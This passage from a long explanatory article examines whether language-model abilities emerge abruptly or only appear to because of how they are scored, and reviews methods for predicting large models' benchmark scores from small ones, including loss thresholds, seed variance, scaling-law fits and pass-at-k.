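Here p is the accuracy on each step, and the formula assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes. With a success rate of 50%, a model can complete tasks of 34 steps if p is 0.98, 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 steps if p is 0.999. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would be barely visible on a graph of accuracy per step, yet it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. For someone who wants to give a model a long task, the sudden rise in whole-task success is a real change in what the model can be used for.

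Sometimes exact match is stricter than users would be. *StepBench* (2026) tests whether models can put the steps of real-world procedures in order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the reference order 86.8% of the time for two-step procedures and 33.1% for those with nine or more steps. On a partial-credit scale based on edit distance, where higher is better, its score for the same groups fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Some orders marked wrong under exact match may have been valid, because certain steps can be done in either order.

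Schaeffer and colleagues say the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they do not claim that users always want partial credit. They say they know of no study of whether people's own judgements have thresholds. Their argument for continuous metrics is about forecasting, and on this point Wei largely agrees. He thinks a smoothly improving metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score that matters, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

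### Many emergent tasks have one-token answers

If the answer's length, L, is 1, then p^L equals p, so length cannot explain a jump. Wei and colleagues made this objection in 2022, when people were already suggesting that all-or-nothing scoring caused emergence. Several of their main examples, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and Word in Context, are classification tasks, in which the model chooses between options. They also noted that when models write out their reasoning, the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance too, which the scoring of final answers doesn't explain.

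The reply for classification tasks is that accuracy also imposes a threshold, because it counts only whether the correct option is the most probable one, and that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. But a continuous metric may still not show when accuracy will rise. Wei and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers on three emergent classification tasks. Across the smaller models the two moved together, and accuracy rose substantially only when they separated. Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the incorrect answers too, so a smooth curve for the correct answer alone would not have been enough to forecast the rise.

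### Some tasks jump on other metrics too

Wei and colleagues also rescored three emergent tasks that require written answers, using every metric BIG-Bench provided for them, including several that give partial credit. The jumps remained in all cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU, a common metric for translations, compares runs of one to four words in the model's answer with those in a reference text. It then multiplies the results for each length, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer contains no run of four words, so it can score zero even if it is identical to the reference. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another metric based on overlapping text, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

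That answer does not work for loss, which is continuous. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that the loss curve bent at the same scale as the score jumped. Wei singles out the bend for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet as large and hard to predict. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, said that discontinuities remain even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases, but that researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics.

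### What the argument proves

For many tasks, especially those that require several correct tokens in a row, the argument explains the sharp jumps well without supposing that anything abrupt happened inside the model. This does not rule out abrupt changes altogether, and Schaeffer and colleagues became more careful about this between versions of their paper. In a caption in the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the researcher's chosen metrics create emergent abilities. In the published version, they changed the caption to say that the choice of metric can explain them, and added a passage on limitations saying that language models may still have emergent abilities.

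Rylan Schaeffer made a bolder claim about artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments do not support this. The researchers already had the results for models of all sizes, and showed that a different metric made the progression look smooth. They never fitted a curve to small models and used it to predict the score of a larger one they had not yet tested.

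To turn the explanation into a forecast, a researcher would need to know, among other things, how p, the probability of getting each token right, will grow on the answers themselves. The average loss on ordinary text can fall without any improvement on a particular task. The forecast of p has to be very accurate if the answers are long. If a researcher predicts a p of 0.98 for the next model and the actual value is 0.99, the predicted exact-match rate on 50-token answers is 36%, while the actual rate is about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with continuous metrics, or with large amounts of test data if a threshold metric is necessary, and later researchers have adopted the idea of measuring small models very finely.

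The researcher must also know how p determines the score. This is fairly easy in arithmetic, because the length of the answer is known and p^L is at least a starting point. Most tasks have no such formula, and estimating the relationship from data requires some models that already score above chance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that abilities are in this sense still unpredictable, because the paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Barak writes in Windows on Theory that many real tasks require success at several smaller ones, and that we may not know how to divide a task into predictable parts before we have solved it.

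## Are there reasons to expect that some abilities will always appear abruptly?

The way tasks are scored explains many of the jumps researchers reported in 2022, but some remain under continuous metrics. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which concern how models learn rather than how testers grade them. If any of these is right, better metrics will not make every curve smooth. That would not settle whether anyone could predict the jumps.

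### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, since neither size nor compute alone determines it. They trained three main models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested these models on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same basic design and were trained on the same mixture of text.

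Models with equal loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute instead of loss, models of different sizes fell on separate curves on most benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

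They then checked whether the flat stretch came from the scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this did not show any improvement at the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts its full confidence in option A scores 1.5 if the correct answers are spread evenly, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 without using the question either. Their models did not beat 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. They suspect the same problem in Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA, where they calculate that only the largest model did better than guessing. That calculation relies on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled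 the scores.

This is some of the best evidence that a flat curve can be real, but there are objections to all four benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues point out that MMLU scores jump once a model has learned the multiple-choice format, so the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval might be the point at which models learn to answer such questions, rather than when they acquire the knowledge. That can't explain GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. But Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, so its flat stretch may come from the metric.

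The scores also rose gradually from the threshold rather than jumping at it. The difficulty for a forecaster is predicting where the rise will begin, rather than how steep it will be. The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

### Abilities that need several skills

Some tasks require several skills, and a model that lacks one of them will fail however good it is at the others. Okawa and colleagues (2023) found that the ability to do such a task appears when the model learns the last skill it needs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls this the multiplicative emergence effect, because if success on each skill is independent of the others, the chance of solving the task is the product of the success rates.

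Suppose a word problem requires a model to understand the question, choose the right operation and calculate the result. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Understanding | Choosing | Calculating | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 2% | 0.6% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 5% | 2.8% |
| C | 90% | 85% | 10% | 7.7% |
| D | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

From A to C, two of the skills improve by 30 points or more, but the score barely rises because the model still can't calculate. This resembles the p^L argument about long answers, but here the cause is the task rather than the scoring. Even if a tester gave partial credit for the final number, they would find that the model could not solve the problem.

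However, the multiplication explains the flat stretch better than it explains the jump. Model D's score rises steeply because its calculation improves steeply. The other two skills were nearly complete by then, so if calculation had improved slowly, the score would have risen slowly too. The multiplication doesn't explain why calculation improved so quickly.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model in which gradual learning produces a sudden jump in ability. Each regularity that a neural network has learned is a point, and two points are linked if the network can combine them. A task becomes possible when enough of the points it needs belong to one cluster. In the simplest random networks, an average of 0.9 links per point leaves only small, scattered clusters, while an average of 1.5 joins about 58% of the points into one. Each new link is a tiny change, but the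 largest cluster grows very fast once the average passes one, a transition that mathematicians call percolation.

It is not clear how much of this applies to language models. Anwar and colleagues' survey lists as open questions whether the multiplicative effect explains the abilities that researchers have observed in practice, and how to validly break an ability into parts. A division into three skills that looks natural to a person may not match what the model does.

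### How a smooth loss can hide many jumps

If individual abilities arrive suddenly, it may seem odd that the total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in which a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each of them all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple version of the equation:

loss ≈ sum of p_i over all the skills i that the model has not yet learned

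Here p_i is how often predicting text requires skill i. The model learns the most common skills first. The frequencies have a heavy tail, meaning a great many skills are rare.

For example, suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the first 10 skills still lacks the skill needed in 5.8% of cases. This falls to 0.60% after 100 skills and 0.06% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the loss from missing skills to about a tenth, which is a power law. Yet the model learns the 500th skill, which is needed about twice in a million cases, in a single step that would be obvious on a test of that skill but too small to notice in the total loss.

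Researchers have studied this idea with a toy problem called multitask sparse parity. In each task, the network must determine whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros contain an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks come up far more often in training than others. According to the textbook, the network learns each task along an S-shaped curve while the total loss falls smoothly.

This gives the most direct reason to expect jumps to continue. If the distribution of skills is heavy-tailed, there are always more rare skills to learn, so models of any size will be just short of learning some of them. But the same theory implies that models learn skills in order, from most to least common. If researchers knew how common a skill was, they could work out its place in that order and use the loss curve to estimate when a model would learn it.

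A smooth loss curve cannot confirm the explanation, because many gradual improvements would also add up to a smooth curve. The simple equation assumes that skills are all-or-nothing, so it can't be evidence that they are. Its prediction also applies mainly to narrow tasks. MMLU must draw on many skills, whose separate jumps should average out into a gradual rise. If MMLU scores do stay flat and then bend upward, as Du and colleagues found, there must be another reason, such as a single skill that all the questions require.

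### Luck between training runs

Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. Depending on the seed, the results across sizes looked like either a smooth rise or a sudden breakthrough.

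Suppose a researcher trains 20 models at each of five sizes, and every model scores either 5% or 95%.

| Size | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 12 | 59% | 95% |
| 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 95% |

The mean score rises smoothly and would be easy to extrapolate, reaching 59% at size 4. But if a developer can afford only one run at that size, the run has a 60% chance of scoring 95% and a 40% chance of scoring 5%, so a forecast of 59% would be wrong by either 36 or 54 points. A developer who trains one model at size 3 and one at size 4 has a 36% chance of seeing a dramatic jump, a 48% chance of seeing no change, and a 16% chance of seeing a collapse, even though the underlying trend is the same in every case.

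Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous metric, and the runs still formed two groups, so the scoring did not create them. Part of the trend was abrupt. No run succeeded until the networks reached three layers or, in another series, two attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others), and then a group of successful runs appeared. Most runs still failed at that size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the size at which success becomes possible.

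Luck can also produce inverse scaling. In a counting task, the mean score fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, and the mean fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

In an experiment closer to ordinary language, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fit two different rules. The English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the other rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the model had learned the wrong rule. The larger models followed a single rule more consistently, which made the result of any one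 run harder to predict.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took a model with 0.5 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25%, which is chance level, or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance level or better on the same mixture. The smaller model's runs differed mainly in whether the model had relearned how to give a valid answer, although some of the successful ones also recovered some knowledge. All the other layers started from the same trained parameters in every run, so the runs may not vary as models trained from scratch would.

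### Sudden changes during training

Physicists call an abrupt change in a material, such as freezing, a phase transition, and some researchers believe that neural networks go through something similar. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for one by training a network with only 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, with five different random seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but the model's words changed within a fairly short period. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the number of different incorrect words rose to a peak and then fell sharply.

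They also divided the generated text into stretches of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Early in training the ratio was close to 1, as it would be for rare, random events. Later it settled below 1, which Hong and Hong took as a sign that the model had reorganised itself. But the ratio would fall even without reorganisation. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q, so it must fall as the model gets more words right, and the ratio for incorrect words must rise.

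A word counts as correct only if the model gets every character right, so this is a threshold metric of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Their explanation could account for much of what Hong and Hong observed. The change also happened during one model's training, so it does not show that an ability would appear abruptly in a series of finished models of increasing size.

Grokking is a better-established sudden change, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes changes inside the network that build up while its accuracy on new examples stays flat. A researcher who could measure this build-up would have some warning of the jump, which counts against the view that jumps are unforeseeable. Whether such measures exist for the abilities of large language models is another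 of Anwar and colleagues' open questions.

### Does abruptness make an ability unpredictable?

Some people expect surprises to continue because of the nature of neural networks, whatever the cause of any particular jump. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but an ability belongs to the whole network, and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of the parts. Networks are also extremely sensitive to their initial parameters. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one of them by about 10^−10 had as much effect as replacing them all with new random values. He concludes that predicting when a network will acquire a given ability is practically impossible.

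However, loss is also a property of the whole network, and researchers can predict it well. In the MMLU experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the overall training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, even though the losses on the MMLU answers did not. The starting point therefore affects some results much more than others, and we can't tell from complexity alone which abilities will be unpredictable.

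A more specific argument for lasting emergence would need three premises:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly because of how models learn, not only because of how testers score them.
2. The causes will continue to operate in larger models.
3. Nothing that researchers can measure in smaller models shows when such an ability will appear.

If all three are true, some abilities will keep appearing without warning.

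The first premise is probably true of some abilities. The clustering in small networks still appeared under a continuous metric, and Wei and colleagues found bends in the loss itself on three tasks. It is much less clear how many of the well-known cases in large models belong in this group.

The second depends largely on whether toy models resemble large ones. The toy tasks were chosen because each has a definite rule that a network either finds or misses, and few benchmarks have one. Zhao and colleagues also found that successful runs became the majority as networks grew, so luck may matter only within a limited range of sizes for each ability. But luck may still decide whether a larger model learns harder abilities. Hardly anyone can afford to train dozens of very large models to find out. Du and colleagues caution that new tipping points are not guaranteed at larger scales.

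The third premise is the weakest, because each proposed cause suggests something to measure. For example, if an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold, researchers might estimate that threshold at 2.2. The invented loss curve used earlier to illustrate the power law reaches 2.2 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true threshold is 2.25, the ability will appear at about half that compute. A twofold error would be tolerable for many purposes, and far better than having no forecast.

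But Du and colleagues found their threshold only by watching models cross it, as did the researchers who found the perplexity threshold. Since equal loss means equal scores, a small model trained for a very long time could reveal the threshold for a large one, but this wouldn't reduce the compute needed for the first crossing. The best split between parameters and tokens is by definition the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, so with the same text and training method, no model can cross the threshold with less compute than a model with that split needs. A known threshold helps a developer plan later models, but it can't be used to predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

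Breaking an ability into its component skills is more promising, because some of those skills may already be improving in small models. In the word-problem example, a forecaster who tested calculation separately would see accuracy rise from 2% to 5% to 10%, and would know that calculation was limiting performance on the whole problem. If calculation were also stuck at zero, the forecaster would have to divide it further, and might never reach a part that shows progress. The frequency of skills would also be a good guide to when an ability will appear, if anyone could list the skills a task requires and count how often the training text calls for them.

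Even if we knew the threshold, the skills and their frequencies exactly, results would still vary between training runs. Someone who had trained many small models might be able to predict a 60% chance that a model of the next size would succeed, which would be useful to a developer or a safety team. But if the developer then trained one model and it succeeded, that result would barely distinguish the 60% forecast from one of 50% or 80%. Testing the method would require many such forecasts, on different abilities or different models.

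## How well can a developer predict a large model's scores from its own small models?

A developer has the best chance of predicting a large model's scores if it trained the small models itself. It can use the same training text, design and tests at every size, so that little changes except scale. It can also test the small models far more thoroughly than a benchmark requires, for instance by having them attempt each problem thousands of times. Researchers working under these conditions have tried using formulas to predict a score directly from compute, and to predict a loss first and then convert it into a score.

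### GPT-4's coding scores

The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2023, when OpenAI published its predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the test of writing short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's sampled programs that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a set of problems, and fitted

−mean of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

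where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. No model in the fit had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Logarithms make differences between very low pass rates visible. On an ordinary graph, 0.1% and 1% look almost the same, but their logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6. If k is 0.2 and the left side of the equation is 4.0 for a model with a thousandth of the target's compute, three tenfold increases in compute lower it to 2.5, 1.6 and then 1.0. If all the problems are equally hard, these four values correspond to pass rates of 1.8%, 8%, 20% and 37%. A power law in the logarithm can therefore describe a score that starts near zero and climbs steeply.

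The method cannot use a pass rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once when given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The graph in its report covers the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI did not give a numerical error for any group.

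Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, since nobody can estimate a trend from scores of zero. But those were the problems on which GPT-4 was most likely to do something no small model had done. The forecast is good evidence that developers can extrapolate an ability once small models occasionally succeed at it, and many attempts per problem can reveal successes that a single attempt would miss.

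A forecast of the mean logarithm of pass rates also doesn't determine the usual benchmark score, which is the average pass rate. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems averages 50%, and a model with 30% on both averages 30%, yet both have the same mean logarithm. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity because pass rates within a group are more alike. The published predictions for GPT-4 are for the mean logarithm in each group, not for its score of 67.0% on all of HumanEval.

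OpenAI hoped to register more such predictions before training later models, but warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### Predicting the loss first

The two-step fit takes advantage of the fact that loss is easier to predict than accuracy. Researchers usually choose the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which they call the task loss, because it is closer to the score than the loss on ordinary text. The two equations are

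L = E + A/C^α

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The first equation is a power law with an irreducible part E, applied to the task loss L. Researchers who vary the number of parameters N and training tokens D separately replace A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β. The second equation is an S-shaped curve called a logistic. Its lower limit, b, is about chance accuracy, and its upper limit is a + b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these limits, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

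*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the largest test of this method so far for which compute figures are public. Meta predicted the accuracy of its 405-billion-parameter flagship model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It used models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP to estimate how task loss falls as compute increases. The flagship used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much. The forecast slightly underestimated the flagship's accuracy.

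The extrapolation from loss to accuracy was much shorter, because Meta added its older Llama 2 models to that part of the fit, and the largest of them had used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. Adding them assumes that models trained on different text have the same accuracy at the same task loss. ARC Challenge accuracy was also easier to predict because the flagship was near the top of the curve, where even a sizeable error in the loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy. This can be seen from the scores after post-training, which were 94.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 96.9% for the flagship.

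### How a small error in loss grows

Errors matter much more in the middle of the curve. Suppose the task loss on a four-option benchmark is L = 0.4 + 0.6·(C/10^23)^(−0.15), and accuracy follows the logistic with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 1. The third column of the table gives the resulting accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy under another logistic, with a ceiling of 75% instead of 100% (a = 0.5, k = 8.2 and L₀ = 1.064). All the numbers are invented.

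| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss (nats) | Accuracy, ceiling 100% | Accuracy, ceiling 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.60 | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| 10^22 | 1.25 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 10^23 | 1.00 | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| 10^24 | 0.82 | 85.2% | 68.8% |

A developer with the two smaller models uses the curve with a ceiling of 100% to forecast that the model at 10^23 FLOP will have a task loss of 1.00 and an accuracy of 62.5%. If the loss turns out to be 0.95, the accuracy will be 69.9%, so an error of 5% in the loss produces an error of more than 7 points in accuracy. The same error of 0.05 nats would change accuracy by only 0.3 points at a loss of 1.60, and by 0.4 points at a loss of 0.50. The logistic is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is a·k/4, or 15 points of accuracy for every 0.1 nats in this example.

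The forecast can also fail when the predicted loss is exactly right. Both curves fit the developer's two small models equally well, because neither model scores high enough for the ceiling to matter. The curves' forecasts differ by 6 points at 10^23 FLOP and by 16 points at 10^24. More small models would not help much. The developer needs models that score well above chance, which is why the Llama 2 models were so useful to Meta.

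### How well each step works

There is good evidence for predicting the task loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, using at most 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP for any one model. They then trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, with 10^21 FLOP, about 20 times as much. They related the training loss to the loss on the correct answers of a benchmark with

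task loss = K·(training loss − E₀)^κ + E₁

where E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible parts of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves extrapolated well to the larger models, and the researchers saw no sudden drops in task loss.

On many benchmarks κ was below 1, so equal reductions in training loss produced larger reductions in task loss as training loss fell. If κ is 0.5 and K is 1, lowering the reducible training loss from 0.9 to 0.8 nats reduces task loss by 0.05 nats, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces task loss by 0.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions may resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or further into training. They did not predict accuracy, because they found loss more stable on individual tasks.

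The step to accuracy is easier if one averages over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate on 17 benchmarks from the loss on ordinary web text. They wanted a formula that would also cover over-trained models, which are small models that developers train on more text than the best split of compute would suggest, because small models are cheaper to run. With M = D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter, their equations are

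L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where the other letters are fitted constants. Changing M shifts the loss curve up or down but leaves the exponent η the same. On a logarithmic graph of reducible loss, models with 20 tokens per parameter and models with 320 therefore lie on parallel lines.

"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens to within 1 percentage point. The prediction was fitted to smaller models that together used about a twentieth of that model's compute. Fitting the equation for loss alone took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The equation for the error rate took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP because it also needed a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

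Errors on single tasks are larger than the error on the average, and Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that single tasks can be difficult to predict. If a forecast is typically wrong by 5 points on each of 17 tasks, in random directions, the average will be wrong by only about 1.2 points. The researchers chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters, or a variant trained for longer, scored at least 10 points above chance. Scores on all the chosen tasks had therefore already begun to rise at a small model size.

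In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) tried the harder problem of predicting each task separately. They fitted both steps using a ladder, which is a series of small models of increasing size. Their targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training these took about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. The whole ladder used 1% of the targets' compute.

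On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 points of the true accuracy. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points. The badly predicted tasks often had scores that varied a lot, so even a prediction that captured the underlying trend perfectly would have had some error. Using fewer small models to save compute generally made the predictions worse.

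These results are more useful to a developer than an average over 17 tasks, but they cover only multiple-choice questions. The tester calculates which option the model gives the highest probability, so the correct option's probability is an obvious choice for the task loss. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the choice is less clear when the model has to write a program, since many different programs can be correct.

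### Predicting the score directly

A direct fit avoids that choice. Krajewski and colleagues propose

−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy after removing the contribution of guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The equation resembles OpenAI's, but it uses the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms, so it predicts the usual benchmark score. It applies to models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, which they set at 20.

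If a family of models scores 40% at 10^21 FLOP and 50% at 10^22, the left side of the equation is multiplied by 0.76, falling from 0.92 to 0.69. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it to 0.52, an accuracy of 59%, and the next to 0.40, an accuracy of 67%.

The test covered twelve benchmarks and models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The fit used models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On larger models, the error averaged 2 points but varied by benchmark. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 1.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, another programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because the models solved few of the problems.

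The researchers also tried a more flexible formula, a broken power law, which has six constants and can change slope partway. Each of the two formulas was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, but the broken power law's average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points.

Krajewski and colleagues then compared direct and two-step fits on the same models. Their direct fit, a power law, had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step fit had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. They attribute the difference to the step from loss to accuracy, which magnifies errors in the predicted loss, as in the worked example above. On ARC Challenge, the two-step curve fitted the small models better than the broken power law did but extrapolated worse.

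Compounding may not fully explain why the two-step curves did worse than the direct ones. Averaged over the benchmarks, they also fitted the small models less closely. Part of their disadvantage could therefore come from badly fitting equations, which a better choice of curve might correct.

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the two-step approach gave better predictions. Krajewski and colleagues' main test extrapolated by at most 6.7 times, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Over such a short distance, a smooth curve through accuracies that are already rising may be enough. Bhagia and colleagues' targets used far more compute than their ladders and had about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter. The loss may be a better guide over that longer distance, which would explain why the two groups' results differed.

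Krajewski and colleagues do have a version of their law for other ratios of tokens to parameters:

−log(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

The average prediction error was 1.8 points in tests on models above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and models with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments.

The constants depend on the training text, so a developer can't take them from one mixture and apply them to another. When the researchers replaced their mixture of web pages, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of web text, the models scored more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the benchmarks. The law still fitted those eight, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. Extrapolation was also unreliable until the models in the fit had passed a compute threshold, which differed between tasks.

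A change late in training can also make predictions less accurate. Meta found that finishing the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with practice problems from GSM8K improved its score on held-out problems by 24%, but doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model made almost no difference. A developer who fitted a scaling law to small models trained this way could have misjudged how fast the score grows with scale.

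### Problems that the model may attempt many times

OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues both included tests in which the model writes its answer. On these, the tester can let a model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This score is called pass-at-k. If the chance of success on one attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt will almost always fail if it tries once, but it has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 1,000 attempts.

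Rylan Schaeffer, who led the work on emergence as an effect of scoring, has since studied how predictable pass-at-k is. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training. For each value of k, they fitted

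−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

with constants E₀, C₀ and α that depend on k. They then removed the most expensive models from the fit, a few at a time, to find out how far away they could still predict the largest one, which used 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP.

On GSM8K, with one attempt or 100, predictions were reliable as long as the fit included a model with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about 1/30. The error for one attempt levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of that size means predicting between 1.4% and 3.0% when the true pass rate is 2%, and between 47% and 54% when it is 50%.

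These tests were somewhat easier than predicting the scores of an untrained model, because the fits could include results from earlier in the target model's own training. A developer still deciding whether to train the model would not have those results.

The constant E₀ shows that a good fit can be weak evidence about models trained with far more compute. For one attempt on GSM8K, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. An equation with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the same models more closely, but its constant was 3.87, which implies a limit of 2%. Llama 3's flagship scores 96.8% on GSM8K. It had different training text, post-training and worked examples in the prompt, so its score does not disprove either limit for models trained like Pythia, but it does show that neither limit applies to language models in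 general. With a few hundred attempts or more, E₀ fell to zero in both equations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict pass-at-k from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution, a correct worked answer that comes with the benchmark. The equation is

−log(pass-at-k) = ξ₀ + K₀·(−log G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions and the other symbols are constants for each k. Those constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models about 100,000 times cheaper than the target. For the equations in compute or in parameters and tokens, the constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300.

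This stability is promising for long-range forecasts, but the predictions were no better overall because the three equations had similar errors. The equation also needs G for the large model, so a developer would have to forecast G from scale before training that model. The reference solutions would then provide the second step of a two-step fit, and the first step, forecasting G, can still go wrong.

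Krajewski and colleagues treat the number of attempts as a variable in a single equation:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

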